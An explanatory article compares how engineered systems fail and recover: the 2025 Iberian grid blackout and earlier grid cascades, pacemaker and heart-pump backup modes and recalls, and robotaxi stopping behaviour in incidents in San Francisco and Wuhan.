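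The shunt reactors could have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. Staff had to decide to connect the rest and then do so by hand. They had 78 seconds from the first rise in voltage until it passed the legal limit. In France, about half of this equipment switches automatically. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

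EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American research institute, puts more emphasis on the grid operator. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and argues that so many can confuse control-room staff. Two power companies with an interest in who was blamed, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the research, but the panel also criticised slow manual control. In April 2026, Spain's competition authority opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies.

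Bialek argues that Spain built wind and solar plants quickly but gave less attention to changing how it controlled the grid. He does not blame renewable energy as such. Portugal had similar conditions but no voltage problem of its own before the Spanish grid brought it down.

### Why cutting off customers did not help

A grid's last defence against a shortage of power is *under-frequency load shedding*. It automatically disconnects groups of customers when the frequency falls below set thresholds, so that the rest keep their supply.

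The rate at which the frequency falls depends on the shortage Δ*P* and on the energy *E* stored in the spinning machines. Since *E* is proportional to the square of the frequency *f*, the rate is

d*f*/d*t* = −*f* · Δ*P*/(2*E*)

Suppose that an isolated grid with 20,000 MW of demand suddenly loses 2,000 MW of generation, and that its rotors store 100,000 megajoules. Ignoring reserves and switching delays:

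1. The frequency falls by 50 × 2,000/200,000 = 0.5 Hz per second and reaches 49.0 Hz after two seconds.
2. Relays disconnect customers who use 1,000 MW. The shortage halves, and so does the rate of fall.
3. After another 0.8 seconds the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz. Relays disconnect a further 1,000 MW.
4. Supply and demand now match, so the frequency stops falling. Operators can bring it back to 50 Hz as reserve power stations increase their output, and then reconnect the customers.

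Spain's relays were set to disconnect the pumps that fill hydroelectric reservoirs when the grid frequency fell to 49.5 and 49.3 Hz, and other customers at six more thresholds between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz. The relays disconnected 2,037 MW of pumps in well under a second, but the frequency still fell from 49.5 to 48.0 Hz in less than two seconds because power stations were disconnecting at the same time. Shedding load can make up for generators already lost, but it does not reduce the high voltage that was disconnecting more of them.

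Load shedding also tends to raise the voltage. Customers' motors absorb reactive power, and when they disconnect, the lines carry less current. Bialek says load shedding worsened the overvoltage in Spain, but that investigators found blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. The timing supports the investigators' finding. One power station measured 443.8 kV almost two seconds before the first pumps disconnected, and Spain had already lost synchronism by then. The voltage kept climbing during the shedding, and relays on one line recorded 485 kV at 12:33:23. Load shedding added to a rise that was already out of control, but the published figures do not show by how much.

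Red Eléctrica (2025) says that its defence systems worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. In the panel's simulations, more spinning mass would not have prevented the blackout either. EPRI explains that disconnecting either customers or power stations tends to make high voltage worse. A better automatic response is to switch in reactors or make large batteries charge at full power. As an extreme measure, operators could deliberately black out the affected region to save the rest of the grid, but EPRI considers this very risky and hard to design.

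Grid operators may be able to find such weaknesses in advance. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes a method that simulates the voltage at every overvoltage relay after a disturbance and predicts which relays will trip after the first. In tests on four standard model grids and a larger one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' time window. On the four standard models, it also found fast changes in reactive power that prevented those trips. The method depends on accurate relay settings, which were missing or wrong at many Spanish plants.

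### North America, 2003: heavy load that looked like a fault

Protective relays also spread the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. That afternoon, three major lines in Ohio sagged into trees and short-circuited. Relays correctly disconnected them, but their power shifted to other lines. Just before 16:06, a relay also disconnected the heavily loaded Sammis–Star line, which had no fault.

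The relay on the Sammis–Star line calculated impedance, which is voltage divided by current. In a short circuit the voltage drops and the current rises sharply, so a low impedance normally indicates a fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that a relay trips below 70 ohms. Normally the line has 200 kV between each wire and the ground and carries 1,000 amperes, which gives 200 ohms. If other lines fail, it might have 180 kV and carry 3,000 amperes. That gives 60 ohms, so the relay disconnects a line that is overloaded but intact. The setting that tripped on Sammis–Star was a backup intended to catch faults on more distant lines, so it covered a wide range of impedances.

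The loss of Sammis–Star overloaded other lines, and within minutes the collapse had spread to New York and Ontario. Load shedding could have worked in Ohio because each lost line put more current on the rest and lowered the voltage, whereas in Spain each lost plant took current off the lines and raised the voltage. The US–Canadian investigation concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped might have prevented the cascade. No automatic scheme there did so, and the operators did not realise how serious the situation was. American standards now require most such relays to tolerate 150% of a line's highest emergency rating without tripping.

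### Ride-through and its risks

Grid rules now limit when a plant may disconnect to protect itself. *Ride-through* requirements specify how far the voltage or frequency may depart from normal, and for how long, before disconnection is allowed. Spanish generators, for example, must stay connected down to 47.5 Hz. Research and regulation on voltage had dealt mostly with sudden drops, such as those caused by short circuits, and less with high voltage.

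The panel wants small solar installations to ride through high voltage as well. It also recommends that Spain return to the 420 kV limit and that network companies check relay settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even harmless ones. A plant that rides through high voltage but absorbs no extra reactive power does not bring the voltage down, so the panel also recommends that generators respond to voltage wherever possible. Red Eléctrica began to authorise renewable plants to do this in October 2025.

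These rules transfer some risk from the grid to the equipment. One Spanish power station, which had measured 469 kV at one point, stayed connected until 12:33:23.5, when the frequency had dropped to about 46 Hz. Its operator told the government committee that the plant had absorbed so much reactive power trying to hold the voltage down that its steam condenser overheated. Replacing a large transformer or turbine can take a year or more, and a grid that has lost several cannot recover in a day. Ride-through limits therefore have to stop short of the point of damage, and the operating limit should be well below them. Spain's narrow margin between the two was a problem for plant owners as well as for the grid.

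### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers can cause the opposite problem by disconnecting when the grid needs them to stay connected. A data centre switches to its batteries and diesel generators when the voltage is disturbed. Its computers keep running, so for the data centre this is fail-operational design.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. About 60 data centres switched to their own power, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand almost at once. Many of their power supplies were set to stay on backup after three dips within a minute until someone reconnected them by hand, so the data centres did not return when the fault cleared. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off capacitors to bring the voltage down. The disturbance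 was manageable, but the same design in many more buildings could cause a much larger loss.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, published a review of the event in January 2025. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending that grid companies study how large customers respond to disturbances and set clearer technical requirements for connecting them. The Texas grid operator has seen similar losses of demand from data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and has proposed ride-through rules for large electronic customers.

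### Black start

A stopped grid is difficult to restart because most power stations need electricity to start, and their pumps, fans and control systems normally take it from the grid. Restoring a grid without outside help is called a *black start*. It begins with a few power stations, often hydroelectric, that can start on their own. They send power along a nearby line to a larger station. Operators then build up an "island" by adding generators and customers in turn.

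They have to do this in small steps. The rotors of one medium-sized hydroelectric generator might store 500 megajoules. By the formula above, connecting 50 MW of customers would make the frequency fall by 2.5 Hz per second, unless the turbine responded in time. On the grid in the earlier example, the same 50 MW would lower it by only 0.0125 Hz per second. Another difficulty is that empty lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Before joining two islands, operators also have to match the islands' voltages and frequencies and bring their alternating currents into step.

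France began supplying a substation in the Basque Country at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and operators reconnected the first 31 MW of customer demand at 13:07. Morocco began supplying the south at 13:04, but that connection failed at 14:34 and operators had to restart the southern island. Spain's nuclear plants, which like Fukushima's needed electricity for cooling after they shut down, all had an outside supply again by 14:46.

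Several attempts to start without outside help failed, including those in Galicia, Toledo and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that Portugal's two black-start power stations succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. A line from Spain reconnected Portugal at 18:36 and sped up its recovery.

Spain had restored about half of its demand by late that evening. The transmission grid was fully working again at 00:22 in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain, which is why the blackout is usually said to have lasted 12 and 16 hours. A few customers waited longer, but Spain had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

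Power Magazine reports that, according to the panel, phone failures at local network companies and power stations delayed the restoration, as did black-start units that would not start. Operators also struggled to keep the small islands stable, because solar installations they could neither see nor control reconnected when the lines regained power. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years, rules for when solar installations may reconnect, and phones that work for at least 24 hours without the public network.

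## Pacemakers and heart pumps: devices whose stopping can kill

When a pacemaker or heart pump stops, there may be no time to repair it, because a person whose heart stops pumping faints within about ten seconds. Spain's grid, by contrast, was working again within a day of the blackout.

### Essential performance and the time to respond

IEC 60601-1, the general international safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires manufacturers to identify each device's *essential performance*, the clinical functions whose loss, or decline beyond set limits, would create an unacceptable risk. The standard also requires that no single fault create such a risk. A manufacturer can meet this requirement by using a part that is extremely unlikely to fail or by adding a second means of protection. If the second means could also fail, the first fault must be detectable before that happens. A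 separate series of standards, ISO 14708, covers implanted parts.

Some devices can meet these requirements by stopping. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein, and a faulty one could deliver a day's morphine in minutes. It should stop and sound an alarm, because most patients can wait while a nurse fetches another pump. But a ventilator that breathes for a paralysed patient cannot simply stop, because brain damage would begin within a few minutes.

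The difference is the process safety time. Suppose a ventilator's alarm sounds 15 seconds after the air stops, a nurse arrives a minute later, and connecting a hand-squeezed breathing bag takes another 15 seconds. The patient has gone 90 seconds without air, which is usually survivable. At home, with everyone asleep, the same alarm may not be enough. Ventilators therefore have batteries. Many also open a valve to room air when they fail, but this helps only patients who can still breathe for themselves.

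| Device and patient | Rough time from stop to harm | Usual backup |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump giving an antibiotic | Hours | An alarm, and a nurse to restart or replace the pump |
| Infusion pump giving noradrenaline, which holds up blood pressure | Minutes | An alarm and a second pump, ready to run |
| Ventilator, patient who cannot breathe | A few minutes | A battery, an alarm and a hand-squeezed bag |
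| Pacemaker, patient with no adequate heartbeat of their own | Seconds | A second pacing circuit inside the device |

### Three resets in 48 hours

A pacemaker sits under the skin of the chest and connects to the heart through wires called leads. It senses the heart's own electrical signals and sends a pulse if the next beat does not come in time. The American company Boston Scientific has distributed about 1.8 million pacemakers in its Accolade family, some of which also coordinate the two sides of a failing heart.

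In December 2024, Boston Scientific (2024) warned doctors that some Accolade batteries contained an unexpected concentration of lithium salts because of variations in how workers had assembled them. Late in such a battery's life, its impedance, or internal resistance, can become too high. The voltage it supplies is approximately

*V* = *V*₀ − *IR*

where *V*₀ is the voltage with no load, *I* is the current and *R* is the internal resistance. To illustrate with invented figures, take a 2.8-volt battery with a resistance of 300 ohms, in a pacemaker that resets below 2 volts. Ordinary pacing draws about 0.01 milliamperes on average, which lowers the voltage by only 0.003 volts. A radio session that draws 5 milliamperes lowers it by 1.5 volts, and the pacemaker resets. The battery can still pace the heart but cannot run the radio that clinics use to check the device.

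The reset ends the radio session and the voltage recovers, but the next session can cause another reset. After three resets within 48 hours, the pacemaker enters *Safety Mode*. A single reset might come from a brief disturbance, such as a flipped bit in memory, but repeated resets suggest that the processor, its program or its memory has failed. So a simpler, independent circuit takes over pacing with fixed settings.

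Spacecraft leave safe mode once staff have fixed the problem, but a pacemaker cannot leave Safety Mode, so surgeons have to replace it. Keeping it there makes sense if the computer is broken, because returning control to the computer could leave the patient without pacing. But in these pacemakers the problem was the battery, and switching off the radio would have prevented the resets.

The backup circuit also runs on the same weak battery. Its pulses are 5 volts and last 1 millisecond, compared with a common setting of 2.5 volts and 0.4 milliseconds. A pulse's energy is proportional to the square of the voltage times the duration, so each backup pulse uses ten times as much energy. A pacemaker normally keeps three months of battery life in reserve to allow time to arrange a replacement, but in Safety Mode the battery may not last that long.

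| Safety Mode setting | What the patient may lose |
|---|---|
| Paces only the lower chambers of the heart | Coordination between the upper and lower chambers |
| Paces at 72.5 beats per minute | A rate that rises with exercise |
| Sends strong pulses | Battery life, and sometimes comfort, because the pulses can make other muscles twitch |
| Senses between the lead's tip and the pacemaker's case, with high sensitivity | Reliable pacing when nearby muscles are active |
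| Ignores magnets | A quick way for staff to force steady pacing |

### How muscle signals can stop the pacing

In normal use, most modern pacemakers use *bipolar* sensing, which measures the voltage between two electrodes close together at the end of the lead. Safety Mode uses *unipolar* sensing, in which the pacemaker's case serves as the second electrode. *A Fortuitous Syncope. The pitfalls of Integrated Bipolar Defibrillator Leads* (Salukhe, Wright and colleagues, 2008) gives the distance between the electrodes as about 100–150 mm in unipolar sensing, compared with up to about 8 mm in a dedicated bipolar lead. With the wider spacing, the pacemaker picks up electrical signals from more of the body, including the chest muscles beside the case.

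Safety Mode also responds to signals as small as 0.25 millivolts. The usual threshold in the lower chambers is at least 2–3 millivolts, according to *Daily Measurements from Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices to Assess Health Status*, so Safety Mode is roughly ten times as sensitive.

At 72.5 beats per minute, the pacemaker waits 0.83 seconds for a natural beat before it sends a pulse. Suppose the patient lifts something heavy and a chest muscle produces a signal of 0.5 millivolts every half second. At the usual threshold, the pacemaker ignores these signals. In Safety Mode, it counts each signal as a heartbeat and restarts the wait, so it never sends a pulse. A patient with a good heartbeat of their own may not notice, but one who depends on the pacemaker has no heartbeat until the muscle relaxes.

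If Safety Mode recognises muscle signals as continuous noise, it paces at a fixed rate and ignores what it senses. But muscle signals that come and go can look like heartbeats. Doctors can usually stop the same problem in an ordinary pacemaker by holding a magnet over it, which makes it pace steadily, but Safety Mode disables the magnet response.

The high sensitivity helps the pacemaker detect natural beats. If it misses one, it may send a pulse at the wrong moment, which can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. A fixed mode also has to work for patients with weak natural signals as well as those with none. For someone who depends on pacing, however, an unnecessary pulse is usually much less dangerous than a missing one.

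A similar problem had already occurred in Ingenio, an older Boston Scientific line. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Update to 2021 Advisory Regarding Certain Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2023) reports 15 cases of pauses during device checks, some lasting about 20 seconds, and three deaths among patients who depended on pacing.

Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, compared Safety Mode with the backup modes in Abbott and Medtronic pacemakers. They searched ten years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 648 major adverse events, such as fainting, falls and cardiac arrest. Of these, 537 involved Safety Mode, 80 Abbott's mode and 31 Medtronic's.

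These counts do not give the risk per patient, because the number of pacemakers that entered each mode is unknown and a well-publicised recall attracts more reports. The descriptions in the reports are stronger evidence. Withheld pacing or false sensing appeared in 204 of the 354 reports of fainting in Safety Mode, but in none of the 71 for the other two modes. If the modes differed only in how many devices had failed, some of those 71 reports should also have described these problems.

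### Three rounds of corrections

The December 2024 warning covered about 13% of Accolade devices, all built before September 2018. About 70% of the Safety Mode events happened while clinic staff were checking the pacemaker, so the check could trigger the failure. Boston Scientific still advised clinics to continue remote monitoring, which also uses the radio, because it could alert them to a device with a problem. The company recommended early replacement only for patients whom Safety Mode could harm and whose batteries had four years or less left. The FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* listed 832 injuries and two deaths.

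By August 2025 the company knew of 1,360 Safety Mode events caused by high battery impedance, including 291 in Accolade devices outside the original group. It released a software update, described in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025), that makes the pacemaker test its battery every day with radio bursts lasting milliseconds. If the impedance is high, the pacemaker raises an alert. If the impedance rises further, the pacemaker switches off its long-range radio before repeated resets can trigger Safety Mode.

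The update turns off the radio to preserve pacing, much like load shedding on a power grid. The patient loses remote monitoring, and staff have to check the device with a wand held against the chest. The company said the update would eliminate the risk of high battery impedance putting the device into Safety Mode outside a clinic, and it stopped recommending preventive replacement for patients who received the update.

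A month later, a second *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) reported that some risk remained. The software still let the radio wake briefly and automatically to check for a monitoring session, and these wake-ups could cause resets. A nearby magnet could also distort the battery test, causing a pacemaker with a healthy battery to switch off its radio. Neither fault directly affected pacing, and the company still recommended the update over preventive surgery. In October the FDA placed the recalls, which covered more than a million devices, in its most serious class (Cardiovascular Business, *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*).

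The next update, in March 2026, corrected both faults. It also corrected a third that could leave the battery status stuck, which the company had found in its own investigation before any patient's device showed it. But Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) estimates that 7.6% of devices with the larger battery will need early replacement because the battery test will switch off the radio. Those devices lose about 11% of their expected life on average. In August the company had said that preventing Safety Mode would not affect battery life.

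The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* adds that the earlier alert may be too sensitive and could lead to unnecessary replacements. Some risk remains for patients who depend on pacing and have no remote monitoring if staff use the wand when the larger battery has three years or less left. The company is working on another update.

As of 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. The FDA's June 2026 update to *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) gave no newer count. The company says the most common outcome is early replacement, so the injuries may include many replacement operations as well as fainting and falls. The rise in reported injuries from 832 therefore does not show that pacing failures tripled.

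### A heart pump that may not restart

The HeartWare Ventricular Assist Device (HVAD) supports people whose hearts are too weak to pump enough blood. A spinning rotor moves blood from the heart's left ventricle into the aorta, the body's main artery. A cable through the skin connects the pump to a portable controller with two power sources. The pump has no valve, so if the rotor stops, blood can leak back into the heart and leave the patient worse off than with no pump.

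Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD in June 2021. The FDA's letter to doctors, *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021), gives two reasons: patients had a higher risk of death and of neurological harm, such as strokes, and a stopped pump might restart late or not at all.

Medtronic's *Pump delay or failure to restart* explains that slight changes in the curvature of the rotor or its housing can make them touch. The extra friction does not stop a running pump but can keep a stopped one from starting. The company identified three higher-risk groups of pumps and published these worldwide figures, as of January 2026.

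| Group | Pumps distributed | Delayed or failed restarts | Related deaths | Patients still using one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 316 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| Subgroup 2 | 174 | 48 | 15 | 6 |
| Subgroup 3 | 1,026 | 60 | 17 | About 124 |
| All others | 21,511 | 175 | 37 | About 880 |

There were 8.6 related deaths per 100 pumps in Subgroup 2, compared with 0.17 per 100 pumps outside the three subgroups. Half of the deaths still occurred outside the subgroups because so many of the pumps were there.

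On an A320, the spare flight computer is already running when it takes over. HVAD patients also carry a spare controller, but to connect it they must unplug the old one, which stops the pump. A patient who swaps controllers because of a minor fault may therefore die. Two medium-priority alarms, for controller and electrical faults, do not mean that the pump is about to stop. For these, the display shows a message to call the clinic, and Medtronic asks clinics to practise the correct response with patients. Patients should never disconnect both power sources at once.

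Medtronic also changed how the controller restarts the pump. The original software raised the voltage gradually to at most 13 volts and tried up to 30 times. A modified version applied 13 volts at once, which turns the rotor with more force. By June 2025, the modified version had restarted 33 of 42 stopped pumps, according to Medtronic's *Data through June 2025*. This is encouraging because doctors were supposed to use it only after the standard controller had failed, although some pumps might have restarted on another attempt with the old software.

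The latest software, which the FDA approved in May 2025, makes two gentle attempts to restart the pump and then up to 28 at full voltage. Medtronic used to recommend disconnecting and reconnecting the power after five failed attempts, but this now does harm because it sends the controller back to the gentle attempts.

### Replacing a working device or leaving it in

Medtronic told surgeons to stop implanting the HVAD but did not recommend removing working pumps. New patients could receive a different pump in the operation they were already going to have, but patients with an HVAD would need another major surgery to switch. In its *Recommendations for Patients and Health Care Providers*, the FDA judges that the risks of removing a pump without a medical need outweigh the potential benefits.

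Suppose, purely for illustration, that replacing a pump kills 5% of patients. That is about 30 times the 0.17% share of deaths related to restart failures outside the three subgroups. For Subgroup 2, the 8.6% share would favour replacement if the new pump had no comparable risk. The comparison is rough because surviving patients have already had their pumps for years, and because avoiding stops lowers the risk of leaving the pump in. The FDA wants doctors and patients to decide together, considering each patient's condition and the risks of surgery.

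Replacing a pacemaker is a much smaller operation, but in the REPLACE registry of American patients, published in 2010, about 4% had a major complication within six months of a simple replacement. Boston Scientific reported in August 2025 that Accolade pacemakers in the worst group had a lifetime chance of up to 3.27% of entering Safety Mode. The company also cites a study in which 52% of vulnerable patients whose devices entered Safety Mode had major complications. Multiplying these two rates gives a risk of about 1.7%, so replacing every pacemaker in that group could cause more complications than it prevents.

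But a long pause in pacing is more serious than an infection, because it may not leave time for treatment as an infection usually does. Patients with an old battery will also need a new pacemaker soon, so early replacement only brings that operation forward. Both points support the company's original advice to replace devices early only in vulnerable patients with ageing batteries. The software update then made waiting safer for them too.

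Surgery to replace a pacemaker in Safety Mode can interrupt pacing. Signals from electrical cutting tools can make the device withhold pacing. It also paces only while its case touches the body, so pacing stops when the surgeon lifts the case out. For patients who depend on pacing, surgeons can first insert a temporary pacing wire, which keeps the heart beating until the new device takes over.

Hospitals face the same choice with equipment outside the body. In September 2026, Abiomed told customers to take certain controllers for its Impella heart pumps out of use because of faults including unreliable buttons and failures to start. According to *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026), hospitals may still use their controllers until Abiomed services them, so that patients do not go without treatment.

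## Robotaxis: when stopping in the road is the hazard

Unlike a pacemaker, a car can usually stop without harming the person using it. The danger depends on where it stops and who else needs the road. A car parked at the kerb is in a safe state, but one stopped in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and one stopped in a narrow street may delay an ambulance.

At level 3 of the car industry's scale for driving automation, the software can ask a person in the driver's seat to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that such a system may be able to stop safely by itself in some places, such as beside a clear hard shoulder, but cannot guarantee it everywhere. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it needs level 4 software, which must always be able to end a trip by itself. Remote staff are too slow to replace a driver in an emergency. After a collision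 in 2023, staff at the American company Cruise took up to five seconds to connect to the car, and a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 70 m in that time.

### The minimal risk condition

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a voluntary international standard, defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre to reach it should stop the car in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for instance by ending in a lane. Once it has begun, the software cannot return to normal driving by itself.

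*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any absolute sense. A car can therefore reach this condition without being in a safe state. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he adds that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition".

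### Stop, pull over or carry on

The options range from stopping in the lane, which is easiest, to driving on to a safe place, which is hardest. The table draws on the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, and on the scale of faults Cruise used for its cars.

| Option | What must still work | Example of a suitable fault |
|---|---|---|
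| Stop in the lane | Brakes, some steering, a view of the road ahead, and a computer and power supply that last until the car is still | A broken axle, or several sensors that contradict each other |
| Pull over | All of the above, plus the motor, full steering, and sensors that can find a gap in traffic and a place to park | A fault that makes it risky to keep driving |
| Continue to a depot | Everything needed for normal driving, perhaps at lower speed, with a backup for the failed part | The loss of one of several redundant parts |

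As an intermediate option, Cruise also had a secondary driving system that slowed the car gradually and steered it clear of places such as junctions. If the automated driving system fails completely, the vehicle needs a separate function that brakes it to a halt in its path.

Braking to a stop is the easiest option, but a car at 120 km/h that brakes at a gentle 3 m/s² still needs 11 seconds and 185 m, so its backup power has to last at least that long. Pulling over can take much longer. The consortium describes a car in stop-and-go traffic that uses up its reserve battery before it reaches the side of the road. Once the car has stopped, something that does not depend on electrical power should hold it in place.

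The right choice also depends on the surroundings. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives the hard shoulder as a suitable place for a car with a minor sensor fault to stop on a highway. For a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor), it suggests stopping immediately.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023: a car that stopped and then moved

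At about 21:29, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, which reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data. Times in the table are relative to the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian, and some details come from Koopman's analysis.

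| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 m before the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h. The software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
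| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The software made two errors. Its collision detector inferred the point of impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The lidar sensors supplying those positions detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the detector placed her beside the car. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but because it registered a side collision, it tried to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software kept driving to reach the outermost lane.

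Both were failures of perception, but the rule for choosing a response was also at fault. After a collision, Cruise's software treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. It therefore allowed the car to drive off after what could have been a side collision with a person. The car did so a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone had looked at the video. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

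Koopman argues that after such a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath the car. He also argues that a brief wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic. Waiting would have worked here despite both perception errors, since staff saw the collision on video within seconds. He suspects that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because the public had criticised it for robotaxis that blocked streets.

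Exponent says the first impact may have been unavoidable, but also calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so the car could have stopped in time only by reacting instantly or by slowing down when the Nissan hit her.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and says that an update would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving a million miles a week, that would be once every ten weeks to two years.

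### San Francisco, 20 December 2025: too many questions at once

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by staying where they were. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up.

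An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that ten remote assistants each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total, and that the fleet normally makes 400 requests an hour, so nobody waits long. If a blackout triples the requests to 1,200 an hour, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are standing still, and the next car to ask will wait 20 minutes. A real queue would grow somewhat more slowly, because waiting cars make no new requests. Either halving the requests or doubling the staff would prevent the queue.

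*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives Waymo's figures for the outage area. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. If ten crews had each needed half an hour per car, the last of 63 cars would have waited more than three hours.

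The filing describes three cases that affected the fire department:

- A robotaxi blocked the way to the burning substation, and firefighters had to spend time moving it.
- A stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- At 17:43, dispatchers asked Waymo to move a car that was blocking a street near a burning building. Ten minutes later, one of them was still on hold.

Firefighters first try to direct a stopped robotaxi with hand signals. If this fails, they talk to the company through the car's speaker. If remote staff cannot move the car, the company can release it for the firefighters to drive. Getting this help depends on the company answering, and that day the same surge slowed Waymo's emergency line. Dispatchers called 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine,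 according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

Waymo suspended its service at 17:55 and told its cars to pull over and park. It then began telling the cars about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights with fewer checks. At a hearing in March 2026, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. It would not say how many remote operators it has per car or how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes are enough.

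More fundamentally, Smith argues that a car may deserve only a level 3 classification if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not, because it still relies on a person. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately could miss this.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026: a fleet that stopped together

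On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Estimates range from 80 to more than 100 cars. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* records that some were on elevated roads, where passengers could not easily walk away.

Police reported a system failure and no injuries. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then used the emergency button to reach customer service, was told there was a network fault, and got out. Others waited longer, up to 90 minutes according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026).

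*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports several rear-end collisions and says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk response. This would explain why so many stopped together, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause as of September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If each of 100 cars independently spent 1% of its time stopped by a fault, a city would usually have about one stopped car at a time. If a server or network they share fails, all 100 can stop at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Tow crews and hotlines sized for the usual number would then have about a hundred times as much work. On Spain's grid, each disconnection made the next more likely, but a shared fault can stop a whole fleet without one car's stop causing another's.

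Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day, and the city opened an investigation. According to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026), China also suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months and had restored it by late July. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

### Should an uncertain car always stop?

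The case for stopping is that software cannot determine whether it is safe to drive through a scene it cannot interpret. A stationary car can still obstruct people, but it cannot run them over, and staff can usually correct an unnecessary stop. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked well in smaller outages. The evidence of harm in San Francisco is also limited. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, and its records show that a robotaxi got in the way on three of them.

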